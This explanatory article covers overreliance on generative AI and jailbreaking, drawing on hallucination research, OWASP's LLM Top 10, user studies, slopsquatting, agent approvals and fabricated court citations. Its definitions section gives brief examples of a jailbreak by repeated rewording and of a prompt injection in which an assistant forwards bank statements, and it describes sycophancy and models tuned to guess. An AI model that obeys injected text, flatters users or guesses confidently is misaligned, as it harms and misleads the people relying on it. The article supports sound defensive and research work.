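# Overreliance on AI outputs and jailbreaking: safety, ethical and regulatory risks for generative AI platforms

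## What overreliance and jailbreaking are

Overreliance and jailbreaking are two ways generative AI services can lead to harm. These services, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take a question or instruction in ordinary language and return text, code or images. Overreliance occurs when a person accepts a wrong answer or gives the service a task it cannot do reliably. Jailbreaking occurs when a person gets the service to produce material its makers meant it to withhold. People usually jailbreak a service deliberately but overrely on it by mistake. Both problems arise from how the underlying model generates text.

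### How a language model writes, and how it comes to refuse

A large language model (LLM) writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. During training, its developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. When a user asks something, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. Many services now let the model search the web before it answers, which helps, but the model still writes the answer in the same way and can misreport a page that the search found.

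A language model writes fluently because it learned to predict fluent text, but its accuracy depends on the subject. Thousands of documents repeat the date of a famous battle, while an obscure chemist's birthday may appear in one document or none, in which case any plausible date fits the sentence equally well. Researchers call plausible-sounding output that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

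Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers test models. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so a developer who tunes for the score ends up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of the dominant tests to change their scoring, and they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much.

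Developers tune their models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and those people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The same paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often a given model errs on the questions people actually ask, and that rate can fall substantially. Still, a company that offers an LLM to the public should expect some false answers to reach its users, in much the same tone as the true ones.

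Developers also use the tuning stage to train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon, by rewarding answers that decline. The model learns a tendency to refuse, but it can vary with how the user words a request, so companies add further safeguards around the model. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the request or the answer and block what they classify as harmful. Staff and software monitor accounts for patterns of misuse.

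### The terms

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something people do rather than feel. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives the everyday example of someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious email, is told that it looks safe, and clicks the link. Trust is a state of mind that makes this more likely, but people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. An employee in a hurry may paste in an answer that she half doubts.

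Definitions differ on whether the user must also have been careless. On the usual reading, accepting a wrong answer is enough, even if the user checked it and missed the error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds a lack of diligence, giving the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues use both ideas. They define overreliance by the wrong output, but when they sorted 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, they counted cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The difference matters when a user accepts a correct answer without checking it. She has done nothing wrong if only wrong output counts, but under a standard based on diligence she has a habit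 that will eventually harm her. It is simplest to separate the two ideas by defining overreliance as accepting wrong output and verification as checking an output against another source, whether or not the check finds the error.

Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting output that is correct. For example, a man who once caught a chatbot inventing a train time may ignore its correct warning that two of his medicines interact. Psychologists call one form of this "algorithm aversion". Underreliance matters alongside overreliance because a service can eliminate overreliance by frightening its users into ignoring every answer, which would help nobody. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

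Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, is one of several causes of overreliance. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to interfaces that make accepting an answer effortless and to employers who treat the AI as an authority.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, is refused, and keeps rewording the request until the chatbot explains how. Most jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and security staff take it far more seriously.

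In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in text the model reads. For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger, which it does. The attack is possible because the model receives her request and the stranger's email as one run of text. As Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, "instructions and data share one channel". In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to defeat the model's safeguards.

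Some sources define prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Readers comparing incident counts from different sources need to check which definition each one uses.

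### Where the two risks meet and part

In both overreliance and jailbreaking, AI-generated text seldom hurts anyone until a person or a piece of software acts on it. The wrong dose has to reach a patient, the faulty code has to be deployed, and a burglar has to use the break-in instructions. The company therefore has a second chance to step in, between the output and the action. Some material, such as abuse aimed at the reader, can do harm without any further action.

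The two problems involve very different users, though. Overreliant users want good answers and would welcome a warning. When things go wrong, the loss falls on them or on the patients or clients who depend on them. Jailbreakers already know that the service is meant to withhold what they want, so a warning won't stop them, and their victims are mostly third parties.

Making a model more accurate, for example at chemistry, is also likely to reduce the harm from overreliance but increase the harm a jailbreak could do. Overreliance does damage when an answer is false, so a more accurate model does less damage per answer, although its users may check less as errors become rarer. A jailbroken answer is most dangerous when it is correct, because a hallucinated step can ruin the attacker's procedure.

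### Why security people list misplaced trust as a vulnerability

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, which security teams use as checklists. Its first Top 10 for LLM applications, published in 2023, listed "Overreliance" ninth, as *LLM09*. A vulnerability is usually a flaw in code, but OWASP described overreliance as a weakness of the whole system, in which a model states a falsehood authoritatively and there is no check that would catch the error.

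Attackers can exploit that weakness much as they exploit a bug. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a coding assistant recommends a software library that does not exist, and a programmer who trusts the recommendation installs a malicious package. The 2025 edition describes how an attacker finds the names that coding assistants commonly invent and publishes malicious packages under them. The attack relies on programmers installing these packages without checking them, so it requires no stolen password.

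The 2025 edition also changed the title, to *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. OWASP kept the entry in ninth place but made false output its main subject and treated overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the consequences worse. The practical advice changed less. Both editions recommend cross-checking against trusted sources, automatic validation and plain communication of a model's limits; the later one adds retrieval of verified documents and training for users. In the 2025 edition, OWASP also states outright that the harm doesn't require an attacker, and gives the example of a company that offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, harms patients and loses in court.

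OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top 10 in early August 2026, with new rankings and research on thousands of recorded incidents. Misinformation now ranks seventh, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure is second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, is third. Jailbreaking has no separate entry and falls under prompt injection in the broad sense.

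The definition of misinformation has also broadened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it now covers output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The 2023 entry mentioned "people or systems" that trust false information, while the 2025 entry described overreliance only by users. The new definition includes systems again, which reflects how companies now use LLMs. A person reading a false answer in a chat window can question it before acting, but in a chain of agents there may be no one to do so before "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", as the 2026 edition puts it (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026).

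Security practitioners are lukewarm about treating misinformation as a leading security problem. OWASP's 2026 ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to an incident record. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list, Invicti reports. Prompt injection won the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

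OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to teams fighting them hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, since a minor threat would also produce few incidents. The high count for misinformation is also hard to interpret. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. A database of AI harms will naturally collect stories of chatbots that misled people, and a tally counts an embarrassing answer the same as a ruinous one. The data support the conclusion that people or software commonly act on false output and that practitioners probably underrate this failure, but they do not establish that misinformation causes more damage than the risks ranked above it.

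### Developer, platform operator, business customer and user

Each party's role affects whether it can prevent a failure and whether it is responsible for one. The developer trains the model. The platform operator offers a generative AI service to users, whether or not it built the model. A business customer buys access from the operator and uses the model in its own product or office. The user types the request and reads the answer.

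An online pharmacy might, for example, add a chatbot to its website. The model's developer shaped how it responds to questions about overdoses during training. The operator runs the classifiers, holds the account records and can block anyone who abuses the service. The pharmacy writes the chatbot's standing instructions, connects it to a product catalogue and decides whether it may place orders, while the shopper decides whether to take the tablets.

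One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and operator. A start-up that offers the public an open-weight model, which the developer has published for others to download and run, is only an operator. It inherits whatever refusal training the developer gave the model and has to supply the other safeguards itself. A law firm that buys chatbot accounts for its staff is a business customer, and its lawyers are the users. If a lawyer trusts a false citation, a client who has never seen the chatbot may bear the loss.

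The party that learns of a failure often cannot fix it. The shopper who received a wrong dosage complains to the pharmacy, which cannot retrain the model. The operator can compare suspicious requests across all its business customers, while the pharmacy sees only requests from its own customers. Statutes classify these parties under other names. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places duties on "providers" and "deployers", and a platform operator may be a provider of the system it sells under its own name and a deployer of the one its staff use.

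## Measuring whether users trust the output too much

A platform operator can measure how well its users rely on a chatbot with two rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

To calculate either, evaluators have to establish which outputs were wrong, by having experts review a sample or by testing users on questions with known answers. Counting how often users accept answers is less expensive, but the overall acceptance rate doesn't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. One group of users rejects exactly those 50. Another group rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the errors. Both groups accept 95% of the answers, but the overreliance rate is zero for the first group and about 95% for the second.

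### From the rate to the harm

The number of bad decisions depends on how often the model errs as well as on how often users accept its errors:

- Bad decisions = answers × share wrong × overreliance rate

A model that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. If users accept 80% of those errors, they make 40 bad decisions. Suppose the operator switches to a model that is 99% accurate, and users encounter errors so rarely that they accept 95% of them. The new model makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, and users accept 9.5 of them on average. The overreliance rate, the share of errors that users accept, rises from 80% to 95%, while the number of bad decisions falls by about three-quarters.

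An operator has to track both the rate and the total, because the rate alone would make the upgrade look harmful. The total doesn't show that users have almost stopped catching mistakes, which matters if the model later deteriorates. If an update lowered accuracy back to 95% and users kept their new habits, they would make 47.5 bad decisions, more than before the upgrade.

Errors should also be weighted by severity. The old model's 40 accepted errors might be mostly wrong opening hours, while the new model's 9.5 might include wrong doses of medicine. The new model does more total harm if its average accepted error is more than about 4.2 times as harmful. The same threshold applies to volume, so a better model that attracts five times as many questions will lead to more bad decisions than the old one did. The measure should also count right answers that users reject.

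### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The two rates show how often users go wrong but not at which step. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the user finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the user's decision.

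Counting how often users accept wrong answers does not show why they accept them. Suppose a clinic's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that he may eat before a blood test, and he eats breakfast. He may never have doubted the answer, he may have doubted it but been too busy to check, or he may have opened the clinic's leaflet and read the instructions for a different test. Each case counts as one accepted error, but the clinic would need a different remedy for each. People can also reject an answer out of general suspicion, without having found anything wrong with it.

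Researchers have mostly measured the last step, people's final decisions. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. When an intervention changes people's decisions, researchers usually infer that it made them more doubtful or more diligent. An operator running its own test can measure this directly by recording whether participants flagged an answer as doubtful, opened another source or found the error, along with what they finally decided.

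Satisfaction scores are much easier to collect, but they can be higher when users rely too much on the output. In one experiment on choosing a car, which Blanchard and colleagues review, participants found search with an LLM more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In another, adding explanations to answers led people to rate the answers higher, ask fewer follow-up questions and accept more wrong answers. Users find a fluent false answer as satisfying as a true one, at least until the error causes problems.

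Self-reported confidence has the same weakness, because a convincing wrong answer raises it. Even the accuracy of the final decision is an indirect measure. In a medical trial with members of the public, people using chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. Researchers cannot tell from such a score whether participants believed a false answer or misunderstood a true one.

### How people respond to wrong answers

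*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments that allow an estimate of both rates. Participants were given seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

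Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers (overreliance) and rejected 7.3% of its right ones (underreliance). People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting answer by themselves. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, although those averages include puzzles where people never opened the chat.

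Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But their experiments recorded only whether participants followed the advice, not how hard they thought about it. Someone who read the justification carefully and found it persuasive counts as having surrendered, as does someone who copied the answer at once. The results are therefore strong evidence about reliance but weaker evidence that people relied on the AI without skepticism.

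Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment that asked participants how confident they were in each answer, more confident answers were more likely to be right. But average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot's advice on a puzzle was right or wrong.

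To test whether people could do better, Shaw and Nave paid some participants in that later experiment 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which caused the improvement.

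### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best not to answer a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that text on the web seldom mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

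In Study 1a, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers and found an even larger drop in how often people declined. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the effect was just as strong.

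| Study | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (recorded answers) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (payment reminders) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 (payment reminders) | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

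When no money was at stake, a wrong guess carried no penalty, so it was reasonable for people to type whatever the AI suggested. But across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

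Financial incentives helped somewhat. Participants in the paid groups gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 2, these incentives reduced the average number of times participants asked for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six and raised the accuracy of those with AI from 10% to 17%, but barely changed how often participants declined.

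That habit was expensive under this payment rule. Participants with AI answered 17% of questions correctly, declined 2% and got the rest wrong, so they stood to lose about six cents a question on average. Those without AI stood to lose about one cent. Anyone could have avoided a loss by typing "I don't know" six times. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often participants declined, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies that tested it. The stakes were small, so a user facing a serious loss might behave differently.

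### Whether users learn that an assistant is bad

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people's trust in a chatbot that keeps misleading them depends heavily on whether they learn the right answers. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. The fifth question tested how the adviser's record affected trust.

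The third experiment gives the clearest comparison. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues picked one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI assistant argued for the wrong answer. The share of participants who switched therefore measures overreliance. Among participants who had learned the right answer after each earlier question, 67% switched if the assistant had been reliable and 21% if it had been consistently wrong. Among those who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

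The 67% supports the 1,000-answer example's assumption that users will accept a larger share of a model's errors as it makes fewer. People found the assistant's next mistake more persuasive when it had a good record that they could confirm.

Participants without feedback noticed some falsehoods. On the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the next question. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, participants judged that the consistently wrong assistant had made more errors than the reliable one, yet they then followed the two about equally often (89% and 90% of the time, respectively).

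Even clear feedback did not always prevent overreliance. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about from the start, 61% still adopted its answer. An operator that only asked these users whether they trusted the assistant would have heard that they were sceptical, and could have missed their overreliance.

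People also had high trust in the AI before they had evidence that it was reliable. On the first question of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and they instructed the assistant to persuade people by any argument, true or false. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may argue for it less forcefully. The conversations were also few and short, so the experiments can't show what people learn over months of use. Still, people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, and they may discover an error weeks later or never. An operator can't count on users to find out that a model is unreliable, and a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the model is accurate.

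### Deferring can be sensible

Accepting answers from a model that is usually right is often reasonable. Someone who would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly alone would get 950 right by accepting every answer from a model that is 95% accurate, although their overreliance rate would be 100%. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

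Checking an answer takes time, and it is worthwhile only when the expected saving is larger. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time and a five-minute check would catch every error. The check is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would lose the user more than 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. By this measure, the plot of a film is not worth checking, but a child's dose of medicine clearly is. An operator should therefore aim for a low overreliance rate where errors do serious harm, rather than a rate of zero on every question. This is another reason to weight errors by severity.

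The objection also weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that people in their experiments can't have been delegating sensibly because the AI was usually wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions that it would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot normally answers film questions correctly had some reason to believe the one in the experiment.

The 61% who followed an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four are harder to defend. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Deferring also makes sense only if the user has a fair idea of how accurate the model is on that kind of question, and participants who received no feedback from Jones and colleagues did not adjust their reliance to the assistant's accuracy.

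### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors in AI output to test how people respond to wrong answers, because natural errors can be too rare to study. If a model is right 99% of the time, researchers need about 10,000 answers to collect 100 mistakes, and someone has to identify each one. Randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI then shows whether the wrong answer caused their response.

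Such a test can't show how often people get wrong answers in ordinary use, or whether AI makes them less accurate overall. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their six film questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. People using those models would probably have done much better than 9.2%. A test in which nearly every answer is wrong also shows almost nothing about underreliance, because it gives people few right answers to reject.

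Shaw and Nave solved that last problem by using an even mix of right and wrong advice, but few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Users of a much more accurate model may be less watchful, in which case the experiment underestimates their overreliance, or they may have learned where the model tends to fail. An operator can use these experiments as a guide to how people react to errors, but the operator has to measure the error rate by auditing answers to its own users' questions.

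### Signs of overreliance during use

In everyday use, no one has checked whether the answers are correct, but an operator can observe how people use them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for behaviour associated with accepting errors. They gave 77 participants a chatbot with planted mistakes and three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

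For the ranking task, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how much further people's rankings were from the expert ranking with the chatbot than without it. For the other two tasks, they counted how many planted errors remained in the finished work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers split these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low.

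They found five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading first.** In the article and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance spent time at the start reading the task before they turned to the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the high-overreliance groups.
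- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item they placed. Those with low overreliance read the answer and then completed the ranking on their own.
- **Editing.** In the article task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while those with low overreliance clicked on particular places to type and delete.
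- **Hesitating and then accepting.** In the ranking task, a few people with high overreliance paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat, and finally adopted the chatbot's answer.

The hesitation pattern looks like skepticism that did not change the decision. Someone who saw only the follow-up question might have taken it as a sign of careful use.

These signals are promising but not yet reliable enough to warn of overreliance. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and the hesitation pattern was based on nine people. The study also gave every stretch of behaviour the overreliance score for the whole task, so it does not link a particular paste to a particular error. More importantly, the chatbot's answers contained planted mistakes, which made heavy copying risky. Copying several paragraphs from an accurate answer may just be efficient. The behaviour is better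 evidence that a user isn't checking the output than that they have accepted something false.

An operator also sees less than the researchers did. It can record whether a user copies an answer, asks a follow-up question or opens a cited source, but it usually can't see whether the user edits the text in another program or calls a colleague to confirm it. Blanchard and colleagues list opening sources as a trace worth recording, but none of the five patterns involves it. Before using these signals to decide when to interrupt people, an operator could test them on a sample of answers that experts have checked for errors, to see whether the users who appear careless are the ones who accept the errors.

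## How misplaced trust becomes a security or safety failure

The harm from an accepted error depends on what happens next and who has a chance to notice it. The opposing lawyer and the judge can catch a fake court case generated by a chatbot before it affects a ruling, but a patient who believes a wrong dose may take it a minute later, before anyone else can check it.

### Packages that do not exist

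Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code they download from public registries. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and a single command installs a package from either. Coding assistants often include these commands in their answers, and sometimes they invent the package's name.

Trying to install a package that an AI model invented usually does no damage, because the registry has no package of that name. The installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But if an attacker has registered the name, as in OWASP's scenario, the command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

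In April 2026, Churilov gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and in November checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The models had invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

Spracklen and colleagues had used the same prompts to test 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models invented 21.7%. DeepSeek's open-weight model now does about as well as its commercial rivals, but the lowest rate in the newer test (3.63%) is no better than the lowest in the older one (3.59%). The prompts have been public since January 2025, so developers may have trained the newer models on them, which would make the 2026 rates misleadingly low. Companies have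 also released newer models since April, and Churilov did not test agents that look up packages as they work.

Attackers have so far taken few of these names. Of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach the customers of several AI companies.

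Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a harmless mistake but not an attack, because the attacker will already have registered the package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages that someone had registered to occupy a name or to resemble a better-known one. Churilov's rates exclude such names, since a name counts as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote the answer. The rates therefore measure how often models produce names that attackers could later register, and they understate how often a programmer would install the wrong package today.

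Before installing an unfamiliar package, a programmer can check who published it, how old it is and how many people use it. A company can avoid relying on each programmer to make these checks by restricting installations to an approved list. Registries can also block some invented names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 invented Python package names, PyPI's security team replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration.

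### Insecure code

An assistant can also write insecure code that uses only genuine packages. For example, a programmer might ask for a login page and get code that passes visitors' input straight to the database. The page works in normal use, but a visitor who types a database command in place of a name may be able to read everyone's records.

The programmer is unlikely to find this flaw by trying out the page, because it does what she asked for. A reviewer who knows how attackers work, or a program that scans code for known weaknesses, could find it before release. OWASP therefore recommends secure coding practices as a defence against misinformation. A malicious package can do its damage on installation, but insecure code harms nobody until an attacker finds the flaw, so a company that has already released such code may still have time to repair it.

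### Approving an agent's actions by habit

A coding agent can install packages, run commands and change files by itself. Many agents ask the user for approval first, which makes the user's decision the main check on harmful actions. But users can easily fall into the habit of approving everything.

Suppose an agent asks a programmer for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do damage. If she needs 30 seconds to read each request properly, she will spend 50 minutes a day reading and catch one harmful request every ten working days. That is more than eight hours of reading per catch, which is worthwhile if it saves the customer database but not if it prevents a misnamed file. It is hard for her to tell which requests are dangerous because they all appear in the same box with the same button.

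The agent's good record may make her even less careful. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had been able to confirm that an assistant was reliable were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The participants were answering quiz questions, so this is only indirect evidence about programmers and agents.

A company investigating an incident may find that someone approved every step the agent took, but the log doesn't show whether that person read the requests. Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable than human approval because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if a programmer approves the deletion, and a recent backup makes a mistaken deletion much less serious.

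### Answers that an attacker has altered

Many assistants read web pages or the user's documents before they answer. An attacker who can place text where an assistant will read it, such as in a product review, may be able to change the answer. The text can be a prompt injection that instructs the model to recommend a particular product, or just a false statement that the model repeats. In both cases, the user can't tell the altered answer from an ordinary one.

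A man might ask an assistant for his bank's phone number, get one that a fraudster has planted, and read out his card details to the person who answers. With an ordinary search engine, he might have seen the bank's own website listed next to the fraudster's. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how assistants are replacing a list of pages with a single answer combined from several sources. This gives the man less chance to notice that one of the sources looks odd.

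Opening the page the assistant cites will help if the assistant misreported an accurate page. It will also help if the assistant made up the answer and attributed it to a real source, which Sadeddine and colleagues warn can happen. But if the fraudster wrote the page, it will show the same false number. The man needs a source the fraudster could not have altered, such as the back of his bank card. The operator could have stopped the fraud earlier by having the assistant take banks' phone numbers only from the banks' own websites.

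### Medical advice

A model that does well on medical questions may still be of little help to a patient. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten clinical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. According to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, people who used an LLM did worse on both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

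Something therefore went wrong between the model's knowledge and the person's decision. A woman with chest pain might not mention that it spreads to her arm, so the model would give a sensible answer to an incomplete description. The model might also list several possible conditions and she might pick the wrong one, or it might correctly tell her to go to hospital and she might decide to wait. Any of these failures could keep her from getting treatment in time, but only some are overreliance, since ignoring correct advice is underreliance.

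Operators should test a health chatbot with people before launch and score what those people decide, because a high score on a medical exam would not have revealed the problem Bean and colleagues found. A model that prompts users for missing symptoms before it answers could also prevent some of these failures. Newer models may be better at this than the ones in the study, but operators can only find out by repeating the test with people.

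A clinician can check an LLM's answer against their own knowledge, but a reminder to do so may not be enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The warning made no difference to how the students took its diagnostic advice. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse may still notice a wrong dose before the patient receives it. A patient at home usually has no such protection, and one who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be reluctant to seek a second opinion.

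### Fabricated court citations

Fabricated citations are unusually well documented because judges describe them in published decisions. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of such decisions from around the world. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

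New cases seem to be getting less frequent. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to the date of Robert's article. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and says there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". But part of the decline may disappear as he adds more decisions. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so he evidently found many of them later.

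The database covers the United States best because court records are easier to obtain there. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

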